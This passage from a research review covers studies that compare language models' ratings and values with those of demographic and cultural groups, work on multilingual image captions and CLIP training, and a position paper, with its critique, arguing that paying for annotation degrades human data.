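*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) is the closest recent test. It compared 23 downloadable models with 971 people who had rated how offensive, polite or intimate English texts were. It compared the full spread of a group's answers with the probabilities a model gave each possible answer, instead of correlating averages. This also detects groups that are consistently stricter or more lenient, which Pearson's r misses.

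The models matched White and college-educated annotators best, and men and women about equally. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average gap between White and Black annotators was 0.089 for base models, which have learned only to predict text, and 0.047 for models further trained to follow instructions. When the team adjusted for unequal numbers of annotators, the gaps shrank but the order mostly stayed the same. This is better evidence of a racial difference than the original study provided.

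Occhipinti and colleagues found that telling a model whose perspective to take can worsen its match with that group. When they told instruction-trained models to answer as a Black annotator, the match with Black annotators fell by 0.033 on average and by 0.074 on offensiveness. Black annotators did rate texts as more offensive than average, by 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the instruction raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Telling the models to answer as women also raised their ratings, although women's real ratings were almost exactly average. The models seemed to be following a stereotype about who takes offence.

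*The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) found that four small models were least similar to annotators from Sub-Saharan Africa. The evidence is less direct because the study described each model using only the cases where it chose a label that no human had given. It then compared the model's pattern of uncertainty with the annotators' patterns, rather than counting how often the model and the annotators agreed.

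Other studies look at values instead of labels. For *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) put questions from the European Social Survey to ten commercial models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, and compared the answers with those of 50,116 people in 30 countries. Richer and more educated people agreed with the models more, as did people in Scandinavia. Muslims agreed with them least of any social group. The researchers scored each person separately before averaging, so a group's small size did not by itself lower its score.

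Agreement varied modestly between countries, from highest in Sweden to lowest in Bulgaria, a difference of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. The choice of model mattered more, with average agreement ranging from 0.58 for the lowest-scoring models to 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.7. A high score can be misleading, since Claude Opus 4.7 often picked the middle of the answer scale, which is never very far from anyone's answer.

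A model's stated values may differ from the advice it gives. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) examined the advice that GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave on dilemmas such as whether to accept an arranged marriage. The advice put more weight on personal choice than local survey answers did, by an average of 0.76 points on a five-point scale. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points. Japan was the exception, with advice that put more weight on the group than the survey answers did. The size of these gaps is doubtful because the two language models that scored the advice agreed only moderately, and because a score for advice is a different kind of measurement from a survey answer.

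Models' survey answers can also be unstable, as Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) warned in *Randomness, Not Representation*. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) tested this in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* by repeatedly asking twelve models ten questions about values and varying the wording and tone of the instructions. In 42% of the usable combinations of model and question, these changes moved the answer by more than the typical difference between models. Every model that answered enough questions still landed on the self-expression side of the map, where Western countries cluster. But changing only the tone could move a model as far as the distance between two countries, so a claim that a model is closer to Sweden than to Germany, for example, may depend on how polite the instructions were.

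## Multilingual image data and the case against relying on pay

The volunteers in NLPositionality all judged English text. Santy also worked on two papers about how people describe pictures in other languages and whether AI models benefit from those descriptions. He then led a paper on the more basic problem of how to keep people supplying good data.

### What captions in different languages mention

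Vision-language models learn from pictures paired with text, mostly captions from the web. Developers discard pairs that seem to match badly, and the usual filters favour English. *Semantic and Expressive Variation in Image Captions Across Languages* (Ye, Santy and colleagues, 2023) found that people describe pictures differently in different languages, which makes this preference for English matter more. The paper appeared at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, in 2025.

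The team used Crossmodal, a dataset in which fluent speakers of 36 languages captioned the same set of about 3,600 photographs under the same instructions. They took the captions in English, French, German, Russian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, and translated them all into English with GPT-4 so that one program could analyse them. The program broke each caption into objects, attributes and relations. For example, it would break "a black dog beside a car" into two objects, the attribute "black" and the relation "beside". For each photograph, the team counted the distinct items in a set of captions from one language and in a set from three languages.

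On average, the three-language sets contained 46.0% more objects, 66.1% more relations and 66.8% more attributes. These figures are averages over all the languages, although Ye and colleagues describe them in one passage as the gain from combining English with French and Chinese. For that combination, the paper's counts give gains of about 43%, 56% and 86% over English alone. Captions from two AI systems, LLaVA and Google's Vertex, showed the same pattern, with gains of around 20%.

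To check whether poor translation had created some of these differences, the team asked 15 native speakers to review samples, and they judged that the translations kept 98% of the important information. The team also trained copies of a captioning model, each on translated captions from one original language. Each copy did best on captions from that same language, even though all the text was in English.

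The connection to culture is less clear, because Ye and colleagues' counts do not fit the psychological research they cite. In that research, Americans tended to describe the main object in a scene and its attributes, while Japanese people paid more attention to relations between objects. The Japanese captions mentioned more relations than the English ones, but they also mentioned more objects, so the number of relations per object was almost the same (0.58 and 0.59). They also had more attributes per object (0.72 against 0.49), where the research would suggest fewer. The Japanese captions may simply have been more detailed.

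The dataset also groups people by language, so a French caption could come from someone in Paris, Dakar or Montreal. Every annotator could read English, and all seven languages belong to the two best-resourced classes in Santy's 2020 classification. Ye and colleagues make a claim about averages over thousands of pictures, and they warn against concluding that everyone who speaks a language sees the world alike.

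### Training on translated captions

In *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations*, Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model benefits from this variety. English makes up about a third of the captions in a random sample of the web, but most of those that pass the usual filters, so they gave captions in other languages a better chance of being included. Santy was the third of eight authors.

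They took 128 million image-text pairs from the web, translated every caption into English and filtered the pairs again. This time, most of the pairs that passed had captions that were not originally in English. The team then trained CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with text, from scratch on several versions of the data. CLIP can classify a picture by choosing the label that matches it best. The table gives scores out of 100 on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, and averages over 38 tests.

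| Captions used in training | ImageNet | Average | ImageNet, ten times more training | Average, ten times more training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.6 | 35.0 | 41.4 | 41.4 |
| Translated | 32.9 | 35.9 | 42.7 | 41.4 |
| Both | 33.6 | 36.1 | 45.6 | 43.5 |

Using both kinds of caption worked best, and the advantage grew with longer training. Translated captions alone lost their lead in the average score but kept it on ImageNet.

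When the team kept the pictures that the filter had originally chosen and only replaced their captions with translations, the ImageNet score fell to 30.4, so translation itself was not the source of the gain. The model seems to have benefited from pictures and descriptions that the filter had thrown away.

On GeoDE, a test that uses photographs of everyday objects from six regions of the world, translated captions raised accuracy by 4.2 points on average. Africa had the largest gain, at 5.5 points, followed by Europe. African languages made up only a small part of the training data, so the language of a caption is a poor guide to which places a model will learn about. All the tests were in English, so the results don't show that the model would serve a Swahili speaker any better.

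### The argument about pay

The people who wrote those web captions were mostly not writing for AI researchers. Santy's next paper, *When Incentives Backfire, Data Stops Being Human* (Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025), argues that data of this kind is especially valuable and that the usual way of paying for data tends to spoil it. They first posted the paper as *Economics of Sourcing Human Data* and later presented it at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. It is a position paper, so it argues for a view and reports no new experiment. Santy has no known talk, interview or post about AI safety, risk or governance, so his published views are those in his papers.

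Machine learning needs data that is both plentiful and good. Developers have had two main sources, paid annotation and the web. Paid annotation produced ImageNet's labels and helped start the boom in image recognition in 2012, while the web supplied the text for large language models. Santy and colleagues write that buyers in the paid market must choose between quantity and quality. Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for online piecework, splits jobs into tasks that take seconds, so researchers can collect a lot of data quickly but can't rely on it. Freelancers on Upwork do more careful work over days or weeks, but produce much less. Wikipedia and Reddit have plenty of useful material written by unpaid contributors.

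Santy and colleagues define good data by its naturalness, meaning it records how people behave when doing something they would do anyway. They argue that pay can undermine this by weakening intrinsic motivation, the wish to do a task because it is interesting or meaningful. Their main experimental example is a 1973 psychology study of preschool children who already liked drawing. Some children expected a reward for drawing, some received one as a surprise and some received nothing. Afterwards, the children who had expected a reward spent less of their free time drawing than the others. Their drawings were also rated slightly worse.

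The paper gives two explanations. People may work out their own motives from what they do, so a child who draws for a prize concludes that the prize was the reason. Or a reward may make people feel controlled, so that an activity they chose starts to feel like an obligation. Splitting work into tiny pieces weakens workers' interest further, because they can no longer see what the work is for. As this happens, platforms raise the pay or tighten the rules, and workers then look for the fastest way through the tasks.

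A worker can now finish a task very quickly by pasting the question into a chatbot and submitting its answer, and the researcher may never notice. Santy and colleagues object to workers handing over the whole task this way, but they do not want to ban language models, since a worker who uses one to correct grammar may produce better data. They also reject replacing people entirely with AI-generated data, because models trained repeatedly on other models' output can deteriorate.

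Their alternative is to build something that people want to use and that produces data along the way, instead of controlling each task. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, maps a home while cleaning it. Few researchers can build a product like that, so the paper concentrates on games. In the ESP Game, launched in 2004, pairs of players tried to type the same word for a picture without communicating, and each match became a label. The game produced millions of labels and helped improve Google's image search. Games could also capture data that is hard to buy, such as natural conversation between people working towards a goal.

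### Does pay really crowd out motivation?

The drawing experiment only weakly supports a claim about annotators. The children already enjoyed drawing, whereas few people label thousands of street signs for fun, and pay can't reduce an interest people never had. The main result also concerned what the children did after the rewards stopped, but a company that buys labels cares about the work people do while it is paying them. The small difference in the quality of the drawings is more relevant, but it is weak evidence for redesigning an industry.

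Comparing Mechanical Turk with Wikipedia doesn't settle the matter either, because the two attract different people to do different work, and Wikipedia's editors choose their own subjects. The paper's definition of quality is also somewhat circular. If good data is what people produce without artificial incentives, paid data is worse almost by definition, even when every label is correct. Data produced without those incentives can also be false, abusive or unrepresentative.

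Santy and colleagues cite several studies in connection with the view that higher pay brings more effort and better work, and they accept that small rewards can get people started. In the plain-language summary of *When Incentives Backfire, Data Stops Being Human*, they propose "suitably-incentivized environments", so they object to relying on pay alone but don't call for abolishing it.

Later research suggests that what people are paid for may matter as much as whether they are paid. *Incentives shape how humans co-create with generative AI* reports a randomised trial in which people did creative writing with AI. Those rewarded for originality produced a more varied collection of writing than those rewarded only for quality. They still used the AI, but in different ways. The trial compared two rewards, so it cannot show how unpaid writers would have done, but it is evidence against the idea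 that outside rewards necessarily make people's work more uniform.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* offers another explanation for careless work, in which workers may be as interested as before but are not rewarded for effort. When an AI system is usually right, a worker who accepts all its suggestions will look accurate, so paying for accuracy gives that worker little reason to check them. Using such payments to keep people attentive can become extremely expensive. The paper proposes auditing workers with a small share of specially designed tasks, which in experiments balanced cost and error better than standard methods.

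The Gondi project also suggests a problem with relying on pay, since some committed translators left when they saw careless ones earning more. They seem to have objected to an unfair scheme rather than lost interest because they were paid.

### Language models in paid work

There is much better evidence that paid workers use language models. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites one estimate that 30–40% of crowdworkers rely on them to produce text. It also cites a study in which 34% of participants on Prolific, a platform for paid research studies, said they used language models to answer open-ended questions.

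Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had paid crowdworkers to write free-text answers, 44 had seen signs of language models in their data. This does not show how many answers came from a model. Researchers worried about the problem were probably more likely to respond, but many cases must go unnoticed, and the figure was 60% among researchers with more than five years' crowdsourcing experience.

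The signs were mostly indirect. Of the 44, 28 had noticed a style typical of AI, 28 had noticed answers that arrived too quickly, and nine had workers who admitted using AI. Nearly all had expected the problem, and 31 of them had taken precautions, most often warnings to workers or attention checks, but these evidently did not stop everyone. Six of the 44 kept the suspect answers in their data without treating them differently, so AI-written text can end up in a dataset that later users assume was written by people.

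The important question for Santy's argument is whether more interesting work would reduce the use of language models. Many respondents recommended short, meaningful and engaging tasks to reduce it. But when the survey asked about the effects of AI-written answers, only two of 127 responses said that fair pay, meaningful work or realistic time limits made such answers less common. These are the opinions of researchers, not of the workers, who were not surveyed.

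One incidental result fits the theory poorly. Nine of the 155 respondents said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey, even though taking part was voluntary and the subject was their own profession. They had not been told to avoid AI, and some may only have polished their wording. Even so, volunteers may take shortcuts when they are busy.

*Are We The Baddies?* (2025) puts more of the blame on the researchers who pay for data. It argues that those who complain about cheating on Mechanical Turk may be getting the data they deserve, and should adopt more ethical practices. Like Santy and colleagues, it holds that the system shapes the data, but a researcher could act on its argument by treating paid workers better, without building a game.

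### Dull work, expert work and who takes part

Volunteers sometimes take on tedious or difficult work. Santy and colleagues cite Zooniverse, where the public helps astronomers classify galaxies; FoldIt, a game whose players work out how proteins fold; and LabintheWild. These projects offer contributors a part in a scientific discovery or some knowledge about themselves. It is less clear what would motivate volunteers to check insurance forms or grade a company's chatbot.

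The paper's examples show how difficult this is. Its authors knew of no game that had supplied machine-learning data over a long period, and the ESP Game did not last. They note that machine-learning researchers seldom know how to design a good game, and suggest adapting existing games or adding scores and competition to ordinary annotation. reCAPTCHA, a dull labelling system, has survived by making visitors to a website read distorted words or identify objects in pictures before they can continue. It has helped to digitise books and label images for self-driving cars, but many people find it annoying and do it because they have little choice, not because they are intrinsically motivated.

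Specialists write for Wikipedia and contribute to open-source software, but they choose their subjects. A developer who needs 5,000 medical scans labelled by next month needs experts to do an assigned task, and the paper offers no example of volunteers meeting that kind of demand. Games seem better suited to collecting conversation, strategy and everyday reasoning, where the developer can use whatever the players produce.

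A volunteer system may also attract a narrower range of people than a paid one, because money is useful to almost everyone, while curiosity and competition appeal more to some people than to others. Santy and colleagues acknowledge that this could leave some groups overrepresented. Santy had already seen a similar problem in NLPositionality, where most of the answers came from English-speaking countries.

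### Is it fair not to pay?

Santy and colleagues accept that people who play a game for fun still create value for the company that collects their data, and should receive a fair share of it. That share is hard to work out because nobody can easily tell how much one person's contribution improved a model. The paper's own theory also predicts that players who expect payment will start playing for the money. Santy and colleagues therefore suggest recognising contributors afterwards, when the reward can no longer affect why they took part.

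This works only if the reward is a surprise. Once a project has paid its first contributors, later ones will expect the same. It would also be hard to keep the payment secret while being honest with people about how a company will use their data and who will profit from it. The paper mentions decentralised schemes that would give contributors a stake in the value of their data, but does not explain how to run one without creating the expectation of pay that it recommends avoiding.

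Santy and colleagues criticise companies that send annotation to poorer countries, where they can pay less and workers may face exploitative conditions. Replacing those workers with volunteers would end the bad jobs but also take away their income. Higher wages and longer, more varied tasks would address the same complaints more directly and fit the paper's criticism of fragmented work.

Unpaid contributors can also withdraw. When Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, let OpenAI use its content, some users protested by altering or deleting answers they had volunteered to help other programmers. The site banned some of these users. Santy and colleagues use the case to argue that a data source depends on trust, and that people may stop contributing when others use their work in ways they never agreed to.
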